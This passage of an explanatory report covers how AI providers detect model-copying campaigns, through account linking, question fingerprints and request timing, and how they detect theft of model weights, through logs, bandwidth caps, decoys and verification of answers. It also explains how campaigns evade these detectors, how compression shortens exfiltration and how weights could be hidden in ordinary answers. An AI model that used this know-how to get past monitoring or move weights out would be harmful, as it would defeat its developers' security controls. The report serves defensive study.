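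An account that connects from many network addresses may be shared. It may also belong to someone whose phone moves between home, the train and the office, or to a program that gets a new address each time its cloud server restarts. Checking whether the connections overlap in time helps to separate these cases, because one person may use five addresses in a day but is unlikely to type from five cities in the same minute.

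The agencies also advise providers to look for coordinated behaviour across different routes to a model, such as the provider's own API and a cloud company's service. According to the advisory, copiers switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one. Large companies also set up automatic switching, to keep their software running during an outage.

One innocent decision can produce four of these five signs at once. If the insurer moved all its claims software to a new provider in one weekend, its new account would run at its maximum from the first hour, all night and from several servers, with a second route through AWS as a backup. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) similarly notes that large business workloads can produce some of the same signals and that volume alone cannot establish malice. The provider could probably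 settle the matter by phoning the insurer, but there is nobody to call about a network of accounts with false names, so the provider has to link them by the content and timing of their requests.

### Who was behind the accounts

The accusations combine several claims: that the accounts worked together, that a particular company controlled them, that the company trained a particular model on the answers, and that the Chinese government knew. The published evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

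Coordination is the easiest part of a copying campaign to establish from logs. The provider's systems record the times of each account's activity and its payments, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for thousands of accounts with false identities to switch to a new model at the same time.

The link to a named company depends on metadata and network evidence that only the providers and their partners have seen, and probably also on mistakes by the operators. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* lists automatic cleaning of request metadata among the tactics the agencies observed, and a campaign that cleaned its metadata perfectly would be much harder to trace. Even a correct match with an employee does not prove that the employer ordered the work, but a curious employee acting alone is unlikely to be behind millions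 of exchanges through thousands of paid accounts.

Showing what a company did with the answers is even harder, because the provider's log ends when it sends them. Sometimes the copier's own requests provide evidence. Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs, so those requests may have revealed the training. Anthropic does not explain how much its conclusions depend on such requests.

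Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot in July 2026 of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. The next day, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that AI researchers saw no evidence for the claim, and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations.

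The agencies repeated the accusation in September. In a report that month, Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, which weakens the researchers' objection. But the report does not confirm the claim about Fable 5. Anthropic says Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, a different Claude model. The only company it describes as trying to copy Fable is Zhipu, which gave up.

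The agencies' lists of copied models also contain some oddities. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. R1 came out in early 2025, before either of them existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the dates would still be wrong, because GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which can be copied without a fraudulent account because OpenAI published its weights for anyone to download. These errors do not refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the lists for which company copied which models.

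The claim about the Chinese government is the weakest. The agencies write that the campaigns happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they present no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* also stresses that knowing about the campaigns is different from directing them.

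The advisory is also not fully independent confirmation of what the providers reported. According to SecureWorld, the agencies cite industry disclosures about proxy networks with tens of thousands of accounts and repeat the story of MiniMax's switch within 24 hours. They may have their own intelligence for other claims, but they have disclosed only part of what they based the advisory on.

The accusers have a stake in these claims. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Caixin Global describes them as champions of the government's investigation. Anthropic used its February announcement to argue for controls on advanced chip exports to China. The US government had its own policy to promote. Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that the government had already accused China of industrial-scale copying in April.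 Lyngaas reported in *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions after the advisory came out.

Not all American companies agreed with this approach. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised copying. Some signatories have commercial reasons for this position, since Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and Meta uses distillation to train models it gives away. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the American AI developers face lawsuits for allegedly training on copyrighted work without permission.

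None of the six companies in the advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless in fact and law and described distillation as a neutral, widely used technique, eSecurity Planet reports. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance and told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations. The Commerce Ministry's description of distillation is correct, and the agencies themselves call the technique legitimate, but this defence does not address the allegations about false identities, stolen cards and secretly forwarded requests.

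A lawsuit might have forced both sides to produce records. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that the American companies lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. The providers could still let an independent auditor inspect their logs in confidence. The auditor would need the account records and metadata that connect the traffic to each company, because the number of exchanges doesn't show who sent them.

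## Linking accounts by what they ask and when they ask it

The provider has to work out which accounts belonged to a campaign before anyone can establish who ran it. The easiest links come from records other than the requests. Forty accounts under different names may have paid with the same card, signed up on the same laptop or connected from the same address. The provider can treat each account as a point, draw a line between any two that share such a detail, and investigate each connected group as the suspected work of one operator.

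Some shared details are much better evidence than others. One VPN server may carry the traffic of thousands of strangers, and lines drawn through it would connect them all. A simple remedy is to weight each detail by its rarity:

weight = ln(all accounts / accounts that share the detail).

Among a million accounts, a card shared by four accounts gets a weight of ln(250,000) ≈ 12.4, while a VPN address shared by 20,000 gets ln(50) ≈ 3.9.

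Skilled operators reuse fewer details across their accounts. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) describes a simulator of attacks on a fictional AI provider, in which a copying campaign averages about 12 accounts that draw on a common pool of about 5 network addresses, 8 devices and 10 email domains. How heavily the accounts reuse this pool is set by a factor of 1 − s, where s is the operator's skill score. For copying campaigns, s runs from 0.40 to 0.95, so the reuse factor falls from 0.60 for the least skilled operators to 0.05 for the most skilled. These values are assumptions, but they show why a provider that relies on shared details will mostly catch less skilled operators.

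Operators also hide their origins. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek had used third-party services to mask where its accounts came from. Moonshot used several types of account and several routes to Claude, which Anthropic says made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation.

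Without these links, the provider still has the text and timing of the requests. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) describes how systems that detect fraud on other platforms use both. Anthropic has tools for finding coordinated activity across many accounts but has not explained how they work, so the most detailed public evidence comes from outside researchers.

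### A topic fingerprint for each account

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, asked what a provider can learn from the questions alone when no card, device or address connects the accounts. The detector in the paper looks for a group of accounts whose subjects are unusual in the same way. Each week, it goes through five steps:

1. It turns every question into an embedding and combines each account's embeddings into a topic fingerprint, a list of several hundred numbers.
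2. It compares each fingerprint with ordinary traffic from the previous four weeks, so that generally popular subjects do not stand out.
3. It compares the accounts with one another and picks out a group whose fingerprints differ from normal in the same direction.
4. It gives the group a score for how closely its questions cluster around a subject.
5. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than almost all the scores from past weeks.

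For each number in the fingerprint, the first step treats every question as an arrow of length 1, with its angle set by the question's embedding, and lays the arrows end to end. Three questions about windscreens might point to 10, 15 and 20 degrees, and their arrows would end 2.99 from the starting point. Three questions on unrelated subjects might point to 10, 130 and 250 degrees, and their arrows would end back at the starting point. A large distance therefore means that the account keeps returning to similar subjects.

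The second step subtracts the total that ordinary questions would have produced. In simplified form, for an account with n questions and a total of ρ, the result is

(ρ − nμ) / (σ√n),

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for a single question in the previous four weeks. If an account has 25 questions and a total of 15, with μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.8, the result is (15 − 5) / (0.8 × 5) = 2.5. The real calculation also allows for the way the numbers in a fingerprint vary together.

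In the third step, one honest person who asks only about chemistry homework can dominate the search because their account differs so much from normal. Khilar therefore built hollowed selection, a version that compares only the direction of the differences. Two accounts with differences of (6, 8) and (0.6, 0.8) match perfectly under hollowed selection, although the first is ten times as far from normal.

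The fourth step measures how tightly the group's questions cluster on a broad scale and on a fine scale, then subtracts the logarithm of the fine value from that of the broad value. A group with a broad value of 60 and a fine value of 2 scores ln 60 − ln 2 ≈ 3.4. A group with values of 60 and 30 scores only 0.7, because its questions are mostly near-copies. Honest groups often look like the second one, for example when a company's scripts fill in the same template.

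The detector sets the threshold for the fifth step by calculating the same score for real past weeks and taking the value that only 1% of them exceed. A common shortcut is to shuffle the records instead and measure how similar accounts look by chance. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) does this for social media. It uses a shuffled network to turn each similarity between two accounts into a p-value (the probability of a similarity at least that high by chance), then combines the p-values for different kinds of behaviour.

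Khilar warns against shuffling here because it breaks up honest groups as well. If thirty students have the same homework, shuffling scatters their questions among unrelated accounts, so the threshold comes out too low and the next homework deadline sets off a false alarm. Thresholds based on real weeks also go out of date. When set once, on early weeks, they raised alarms in 12% of later harmless weeks instead of the intended 1%.

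### Tests on seventeen weeks of real questions

Khilar, an independent researcher, had no access to a provider's logs and used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The collection has no account names, so Khilar treated each scrambled network address as an account. This method counts colleagues who share an office connection as one account and a person who switches between networks as several. The conversations also come from a consumer chat service, while many copiers use an API.

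After developing the detector on earlier weeks, Khilar fixed the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. The data contained no known campaigns, so Khilar added simulated ones. Each used 50 accounts to send about 1,640 questions a week in total, or about 33 per account, which is no more than an ordinary user sent. The plain campaign used machine-written maths problems, and a diluted one mixed equal numbers of these and real users' questions.

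| Version of the detector | Harmless windows flagged | Plain campaign detected | Diluted campaign detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares size and direction | 1.8% | 86% | 0% |
| Compares direction only | 1.9% | 100% | 57% |
| Compares direction, scores up to 20 groups | 1.9% | 97% | 0% |

Detectors that judged each account separately caught the plain campaign in at most 1% of the development weeks, so comparing accounts made a large difference. The direction-only version also caught 96% of diluted campaigns when it analysed each week's whole population at once instead of a smaller window.

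The false positive rates are the share of windows with a false alarm, where each window is a sample of accounts from one week. The rates are rough because only two or three of the 17 weeks had any false alarm. In the development weeks, the 960 windows had no false alarms, but they came from only 24 weeks. Khilar treats the week as the independent unit and concludes that the true rate could be as high as 12%.

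An alarm identifies only part of the campaign. In the development tests, 94% to 100% of the accounts that the size-and-direction version flagged were attackers, but these made up only 12% to 31% of the campaign's 50 accounts, or about 6 to 15 accounts.

The attackers also made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each window. At a provider with 100,000 active accounts, 50 attackers would make up 0.05%. Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low when attackers were 2.5% of accounts or fewer. One experiment kept the campaign the same and added more honest accounts, drawn from different weeks:

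| Accounts | Attackers' share | Campaigns detected | Detected if told which accounts to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% |

These figures overstate how well the detector would work for a provider, because Khilar set the thresholds with knowledge of the harmless test traffic that a provider would not have. The last column still shows that the campaign's accounts always scored above the threshold as a group, but the detector increasingly picked the wrong group to score as the crowd grew.

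Shared payment or device data could solve part of this problem by identifying some of the attackers' accounts. When Khilar gave the detector 30% of the attackers' accounts and asked for the accounts most like them, the combined list contained 96% to 100% of the campaign, in populations of 2,500 to 10,000, though the test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size. A partial list from metadata may therefore be more useful than a better search of the text.

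### Honest groups set the limit

Honest users also ask similar questions at similar times, as students with the same homework do. An attack campaign can be detected only if it stands out more than the most coordinated honest group in the same week. Khilar calls this limit the benign-coordination barrier.

The barrier's height changes over time. Khilar measured the strongest shared pattern among honest accounts and divided it by the strongest pattern left after shuffling their questions. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later weeks. A provider would have to measure this ratio on its own logs.

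Some campaigns are undetectable from text whatever the method. Suppose that an honest group whose questions are statistically identical to a campaign's appears in a share π of ordinary weeks, and that the detector may raise false alarms in at most a share α of weeks. The detector cannot distinguish the honest group from the campaign, so it raises alarms equally often for both. This rate is its power, the same thing as its true positive rate. The honest group alone causes false alarms in π × power of all ordinary weeks, and this cannot exceed α. Therefore

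power ≤ α / π.

If the honest group appears in one week out of five and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, the detector can catch at most 0.01 / 0.20 = 5% of such campaigns. To catch 80% of them, the provider would have to accept false alarms in 16% of weeks. If the honest group appears in fewer than 1% of weeks, the formula sets no limit on the share of campaigns the detector can catch.

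Khilar tested a realistic honest group, a team comparing models on GSM8K (a public set of school maths problems). When the team sent the problems from 3 or 10 accounts, the size-and-direction version raised an alarm in 79% to 80% of the development weeks, about as often as for a copying campaign. In the 17 later weeks, the figure ranged from 34% to 100%, depending on the version and number of accounts. Tests that covered many subjects raised alarms in only 2% to 7% of weeks.

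The detector responds when several accounts move to a subject that is rare in ordinary traffic, whether or not they are copying. Khilar had expected it to respond to the even spread of machine-written questions, but it caught campaigns with human-written maths problems more often (94% against 79%). An analyst who receives the alarm still has to find out whether the accounts belong to a copier or to a customer choosing a model.

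Relayed requests are the hardest case. If a campaign's accounts forward a representative sample of what real users ask, similar honest accounts are present every week, so π is close to 1 and the power cannot be much higher than α. Khilar did not simulate a relay. Real relays might be easier to detect than the formula suggests, for instance if one account switches between several people's conversations.

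### How long a small difference takes to detect

A campaign that differs only slightly from honest traffic may still be detectable after several weeks. For the best possible test, the average wait is about

ln(1/α) / D weeks,

where α is now the probability of a false alarm over the whole test and D is the average amount of evidence that each week adds. D compares the probability of the week's result with a campaign and without one. If a weekly warning sign appears with probability p₁ during a campaign and p₀ otherwise,

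D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)].

A sign that appears in 22% of campaign weeks and 1% of harmless weeks gives D ≈ 0.5. With α = 0.01, the wait is

ln(100) / 0.5 ≈ 4.6 / 0.5 ≈ 9 weeks.

If the campaign resembles honest traffic more closely and D falls to 0.25, the wait doubles to about 18 weeks, and if D is zero, waiting does not help.

The formula assumes that the weeks are independent, that the campaign continues throughout and that the provider knows both probabilities. Khilar also tried a practical method that does not require those probabilities. It took about three weeks to flag even an obvious campaign because it limits how much evidence one week can contribute.

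Nine weeks may be too long, because at 1,640 questions a week the copier would have almost 15,000 answers by then. Khilar trained a small model on such answers to measure their value. The model could solve 3.5% of the GSM8K problems at first and gained 15.9 percentage points from 10,000 questions, which the campaign would ask in about six weeks. Another model, which already had most of the skill, gained 9.8 points from the first 100 questions and no more from 900. The campaign would collect 100 answers in less than half a day.

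Hiding a campaign also reduced the first model's gain. Campaigns that escaped every version of the detector gave it at most 42% of the gain from a plain campaign of the same size. This result comes from one small model and one maths test, and the gains from hidden campaigns were between 4 and 18 problems out of 400.

An attacker can also influence the past weeks of traffic that the detector learns from. In a simulation, the direction-only version's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the other versions did even worse. Khilar recommends keeping old, fixed copies of the reference traffic alongside the current one and checking how the thresholds change. Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before the experiments, of which 74 failed, and the full list is public.

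### Eight workers and forty keys

Timing can connect accounts even when their questions have nothing unusual in common. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) used only the time each request arrived and the time its answer ended.

Suppose a campaign has 40 accounts, each with its own API key, but only eight workers. A worker is a program that sends a request and waits for the whole answer before sending the next. Another piece of code, the dispatcher, chooses the key for each request. Whichever keys it chooses, no more than eight requests can be in progress at once. When one key falls idle, the worker that was using it soon starts a request on another, so the number of keys in use stays nearly constant.

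Forty unconnected customers would not show this pattern. Sometimes many of them would be busy at once, and sometimes hardly any. The occupancy ratio R measures the difference:

R = variance of the total number of requests in progress / sum of the variances for each key.

The next table gives three examples with two keys at four moments. A 1 means a request is in progress, and a 0 means none is.

| Pattern | Key A | Key B | Total | Variance of total | Sum of variances | R |
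|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unconnected | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Busy together | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 2, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

If the dispatcher picks keys at random and each worker is busy a share p of the time, the expected ratio for M keys is (1 − p) / (1 − p/M). For 40 keys and workers that are busy 80% of the time, the expected ratio is 0.2 / 0.98 ≈ 0.20. In one of Khilar's live tests, a group of 40 keys shared by six workers had a ratio of 0.10, while 40 simulated people had a ratio of 1.11.

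A dispatcher that uses keys in a fixed order leaves a further trace. If requests go to key 1, then key 2 and so on, the keys busy at any moment are close together on the list, and the busy group moves round the list over time. Khilar could recover the order of the keys in the client's list from this pattern. That order might help an investigator predict which key a campaign will use next after a ban.

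A provider can also estimate how many workers a group is using. If the group sends two requests a second and each worker takes four seconds to get an answer and pause, there must be 2 × 4 = 8 workers. A provider that sees 40 supposedly separate customers sharing the capacity of exactly eight workers has good reason to investigate.

### From a few known accounts to the rest

The most useful application starts from a seed, a few accounts the provider has already linked to copying, perhaps through a shared card or a content alarm. Khilar's method ranks all other accounts by how well their timing fits the seed. An account moves up the list if it tends to be busy when the seed is idle, or if its requests often start within a second of when the seed's answers end. For campaigns whose keys are all busy together, the method instead looks for accounts busy at the same times as the seed.

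The method chooses between these measures by hiding one seed account at a time and checking which measure ranks the hidden account highest. This requires no information about the rest of the campaign.

Khilar tested the method on a live system with 742 keys and simulated users, and on published logs from Chutes, a public platform that runs AI models. Khilar added simulated groups to the Chutes logs, which covered three separate hours with 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts. Given 20% of a group's keys, the method ranked the rest at an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 within 20 minutes for four types of group. In three of these, the dispatcher picked keys at random, tied each task to a key, or sent each request on two keys and kept the faster answer. The fourth was an honest company sharing its work among its own keys. For other types, the AUC was only 0.64 to 0.81, and the method could not find the accounts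 of one type this way at all.

AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen unrelated account. Suppose three campaign accounts (C) and four unrelated ones (U) are ranked C, C, U, C, U, U, U. The C ranks higher in 11 of the 3 × 4 = 12 possible pairs of one C and one U, so the AUC is 11/12 ≈ 0.92. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average.

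An AUC of 0.92 can still leave an analyst with many wrong accounts. If 40 of 742 keys belong to a group, about 700 are unrelated to it. On average, 8% of the unrelated keys, or 56, would rank above a given key in the group. In an earlier live test with 703 keys, Khilar took as many keys from the top of the ranking as the group contained. For the group that picked keys at random, 72% of the keys taken were correct.

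The honest company had a perfect score, and its timing looked exactly like a campaign's. Timing shows that accounts share software but not what the software is for. With one campaign and ten honest groups of this kind, a search that found all eleven would have a precision of 1/11, or about 9%. Khilar therefore recommends starting from accounts that an alarm about copying has already flagged, and leaving the final judgement to a human reviewer. These seed accounts must be reliable, because the AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.15 when half of them were wrong.

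Searching without a seed worked less well. In all three hours of the Chutes logs, the detector failed to find a simulated group hidden among all the accounts. It did find a real group of 46 accounts that each completed between 183 and 191 requests in one hour, almost all to the same model. Random assignment would typically have produced counts from about 155 to 220, so the near-equal counts suggest that one program was using the accounts in turn. The program's operator is not publicly known, and using accounts this way may be legitimate on that platform.

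### Testing a suspected link with a secret delay

A provider can also test accounts that it already suspects. For each request, it secretly decides at random, with even odds, whether to delay the end of the answer by 150 milliseconds. If the same worker then sends its next request through another account, that request will also arrive late whenever the answer was delayed. The timing of requests from unconnected people will not depend on the delays.

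Khilar compares the average delay after heads with the average after tails, then shuffles the record of coin flips many times to see how often chance produces as large a difference. With 1,999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2,000, or 0.0005. Groups that changed keys with every request reached that limit, while none of the 50 groups of simulated people in the same test had a p-value below 0.01. An honest company that shares its work among several accounts will react to the delay the same way a campaign does.

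A campaign can evade the delay test fairly easily by changing its timing. Some ways of distributing requests produce the same timestamps as unconnected honest customers, so no timing test can detect them. Evasion slowed the campaign when each account had a tight limit and workers were scarce. Under those conditions, the fastest simulated attacker that escaped detection against the real Chutes traffic kept 55% to 61% of its normal speed. With looser limits, evasion barely slowed the campaign.

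The person who designed the detector also simulated all the campaigns, as in the work on questions. Khilar reports that 52 of the 68 predictions written down for the timing experiments held. The failures included the search for hidden groups in the Chutes logs, so the method for expanding a seed currently has the better evidence.

### Testing detectors against unreliable records

Researchers simulate campaigns because no provider has published logs that identify the attackers. A provider can test a detector on its own records, but it never discovers some of the attackers in them. Lee's simulator was designed to measure how this affects such tests. It tracks which sessions are hostile and also produces the records a security team would have, which are based on suspended accounts and reflect delays, missed attackers and wrongly accused customers.

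Lee trained a detector on the team's imperfect records. It judges individual user sessions, using details such as request timing, the number of accounts that share an address or device, and how quickly new accounts appear. The same alerts then received two grades:

| Records used for grading | AUPRC | Hostile sessions detected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The security team's records | 0.313 | 38% | 36% |
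| The simulator's true answers | 0.993 | 99% | 77% |

The last two columns use a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, according to the records in that row. AUPRC summarises precision over all possible thresholds, and 1 is a perfect score. Much of the gap comes from attackers that the team never caught, because when the detector correctly flags one of them, the alert counts as a false alarm in the team's records.

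The gap is likely to be especially wide for copying. Lee assumes that the team eventually identifies only 10% of copying sessions, after a median delay of 90 days. The main phase of a simulated copying campaign has a median length of 33 days, so the label for a session often arrives after the campaign has ended.

Lee set these numbers by hand and describes the score of 0.993 as an optimistic ceiling, because the simulated world is cleaner than a real one. The detector does not group accounts into campaigns, which Lee leaves to later work. The grading problem does not depend on the exact numbers, though. A provider can check for it by investigating a random sample of the alerts that are false according to its records.

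## Detecting the theft of model weights and stored data

A thief who takes a model's weights can run the original model without the owner's filters or monitoring, whereas a rival who copies the model through its answers gets only an imitation. The theft leaves traces in storage logs and network flow records, and these are easier to find because the weights are so large.

### Why size helps the defender

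If a model has a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) and each takes up one byte, the weights fill about 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Dividing that size by the speed of the connection gives the time a thief needs to transfer them.

| Speed of transfer | Time for 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

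The fastest transfer is hard to miss but may finish before anyone reads the alert. Defenders have three months to find the slowest, which is much less conspicuous.

A service that only writes text sends out little data. At 10 billion tokens a day and 4 bytes per token, its answers to all customers total 40 gigabytes a day, so 1 terabyte of weights is as large as 25 days of answers. The 2024 essay *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* predicted that a leading model's servers would send out at most a few orders of magnitude more data over the model's lifetime than its weights contain.

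Video and other media reduce this advantage because stolen weights are much easier to overlook in such large traffic. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate that ten pages of text take about 30 kilobytes, while half an hour of video takes more than 1 gigabyte. They suggest keeping the language model's servers separate from the servers that send media to users.

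The second is compression, in which a thief shrinks the weights before sending them and can repair some of the damage afterwards with further training. Brown and colleagues report 16-fold compression with little loss of accuracy, and calculate that this cuts the time for a theft from months to days. They start from two bytes per parameter, but the weights in the example take up one byte each, so they would shrink only eightfold, to 125 gigabytes. At 1 megabit a second, the theft would take 12 days instead of 93. If defenders have a 1% chance of noticing it each day, the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed rises from 0.99⁹³ ≈ 39% to 0.99¹² ≈ 89%.

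The 16-fold figure comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. A model with 7 billion lost more accuracy, although it also got much less repair training. Other measurements suggested that larger models may be easier to compress, so a cautious defender should not count on the full terabyte.

### Who read the weights

The storage log shows who read a weights file if the owner has turned on read logging. The logging also has to cover every copy of the weights, because a thief needs only one. Some researchers still keep weights on their laptops, according to *Security*, a talk by a leader of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that drafts security standards for AI developers.

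Developers usually split large weights into many files. Suppose the trillion-parameter model consists of 200 files of 5 gigabytes. An inference server reads all 200 whenever it starts, so a simple alert on bulk reads would fire at every restart. More specific rules work better:

1. **First-time reads.** Raise an alert when an account reads a weights file for the first time. New engineers and new servers will also trigger it, but somebody should have a record of both.
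2. **Bulk reads without a job.** Compare each bulk read with the list of servers that started and training jobs that ran. A read of all 200 files with no matching job needs an explanation.
3. **Slow collection.** Count how many different files each account has read since its creation. A thief who takes two files a day stays under most daily limits but has the whole model after 100 days.

None of these rules helps if the thief has taken over an inference server, because the server already has the weights in memory. The thief can copy them from there without another read from storage, so the defenders have to detect the data as it leaves.

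### Where the data went

Defenders can use flow records to total the data sent to each destination. An inference server normally exchanges data with only a few other systems, such as the gateway that passes answers to customers and the store that receives its logs. A connection to any other address deserves an alert, even if the transfer is small. But if the company already uses a big cloud storage service, a thief can send the data to their own account there, and the flow records may show the same addresses as before.

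The total volume is a useful second check, especially over several days. Suppose the service sends 40 gigabytes on an average day, with a standard deviation of 6. A thief who sends 1 megabit a second adds 10.8 gigabytes a day, or 1.8 standard deviations, which would not trigger an alarm set at three. Over n days, however, the excess grows in proportion to n, while the standard deviation of the total grows only with √n (if the days are independent). The distance from normal is

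10.8n / (6√n) = 1.8√n standard deviations.

It passes three on the third day, when the thief has about 3% of the weights.

A service that is gaining customers will also cross this threshold. Defenders can use the API call log to tell growth from theft, because new customers raise both the number of tokens and the number of bytes. If the call log accounts for 40 gigabytes of text but the flow records show 51 gigabytes leaving, the other 11 gigabytes are something other than answers.

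### Bandwidth caps

A bandwidth cap limits how much data can leave the servers that hold the weights. It helps prevent theft and also helps detect it, because a thief under a tight cap must either hit the limit or use bandwidth needed for customers' answers.

The 40 gigabytes a day in the example average 3.7 megabits a second, but the cap has to leave room for busy periods. A cap of 10 megabits a second would allow 108 gigabytes a day. Customers use 40, so a thief could take the other 68 and finish copying the weights in 15 days. If the company also sets a daily limit of 50 gigabytes, the thief can take only 10 a day and needs 100 days.

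Compressing the answers would allow a stricter limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text generally compresses better than weights do. If the company compressed its answers to a quarter of their size, customers would need 10 gigabytes a day. A daily limit of 12.5 gigabytes would leave the thief 2.5, and the theft would take 400 days. By then, a newer model might have made the stolen one much less valuable.

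Experts interviewed for RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) disagreed about caps on output. Some called them incredibly useful and thought they would hardly affect legitimate use, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. Both groups may be right about different services, since a cap suits a text service much better than one that streams video. A developer that moves weights between data centres every day would also need a separate, closely watched route for those transfers.

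### Decoys

A decoy, or honeypot, is a file or credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. A defender might store a file of random numbers under the name of an unreleased model, or leave a fake API key in an old configuration file. Any attempt to open the file or use the key raises an alert. Unlike the volume checks, a decoy needs no baseline, and it can expose an intruder who is still searching the system.

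False alarms on decoy files come mainly from software that opens every file, such as backup programs, virus scanners and search tools. Defenders can exempt these programs, but a thief who takes over the backup program inherits its exemption. It is safer to exempt a program only when it runs on its usual schedule and sends the data to its usual destination. Curious employees also cause false alarms, particularly if the decoy has an enticing name.

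Decoy files do not work against a thief who already knows where the real weights are, such as an engineer who loads the model every week, because that person will not open a decoy by mistake.

### What developers and standards say

Anthropic introduced egress bandwidth controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes these controls as preliminary and experimental. Anthropic's systems can block traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use that might be a theft. The company expected to lower the bandwidth limits over time until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected. It did not publish the limits, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it would take to steal the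 weights of its models.

To set up the controls, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which it says improved its detection and response. The controls were among more than 100 security controls, which also include central logging, automated alerts and honeypots.

RAND's 2024 study had recommended many of the same measures. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to which attackers a developer wants to stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below.

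| Level | Attackers | Examples of monitoring and related limits |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access log |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Logs of all sensitive interactions; monitoring of copies of the weights |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Automated anomaly detection; honeypots; insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on output; hardware protection for monitoring logs |
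| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation; rigorous inspection of devices |

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve. The SL5 Task Force has since started to work out what SL5 would require. The March 2026 first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building. Hardware would cap the data leaving each enclave, so the cap would hold even if every detector failed. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft acknowledges that these restrictions could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs the developer needs.

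The draft lists the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic among its contributors. It states that being listed does not imply endorsement, so the list does not show which of these measures either company has adopted.

### Checking answers for hidden data

A thief who controls an inference server might hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. The destination would then be a normal customer, and the number of bytes would match the number of tokens. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a way to detect this:

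1. The API server logs every question and answer, together with the seed, a number that determines the random choices a model makes as it writes.
2. A separate verification server, which the thief does not control, selects a random sample of the answers.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model with the same seed and compares each token with the one it would have chosen.
4. It scores how likely each difference is to be innocent, and the security team reviews the suspicious ones.

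Innocent differences occur because computers round numbers, so the result can depend on the order of the calculations. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model outputs. Checking an answer takes much less computing than generating it, since the verification server can process all the tokens at once.

The scheme assumes that the log is complete and tamper-evident, that the thief cannot predict which answers the server will check, and that no data leaves by another route, such as the timing of the answers. Rinberg and colleagues also stress that the scheme cannot protect the weights on its own.

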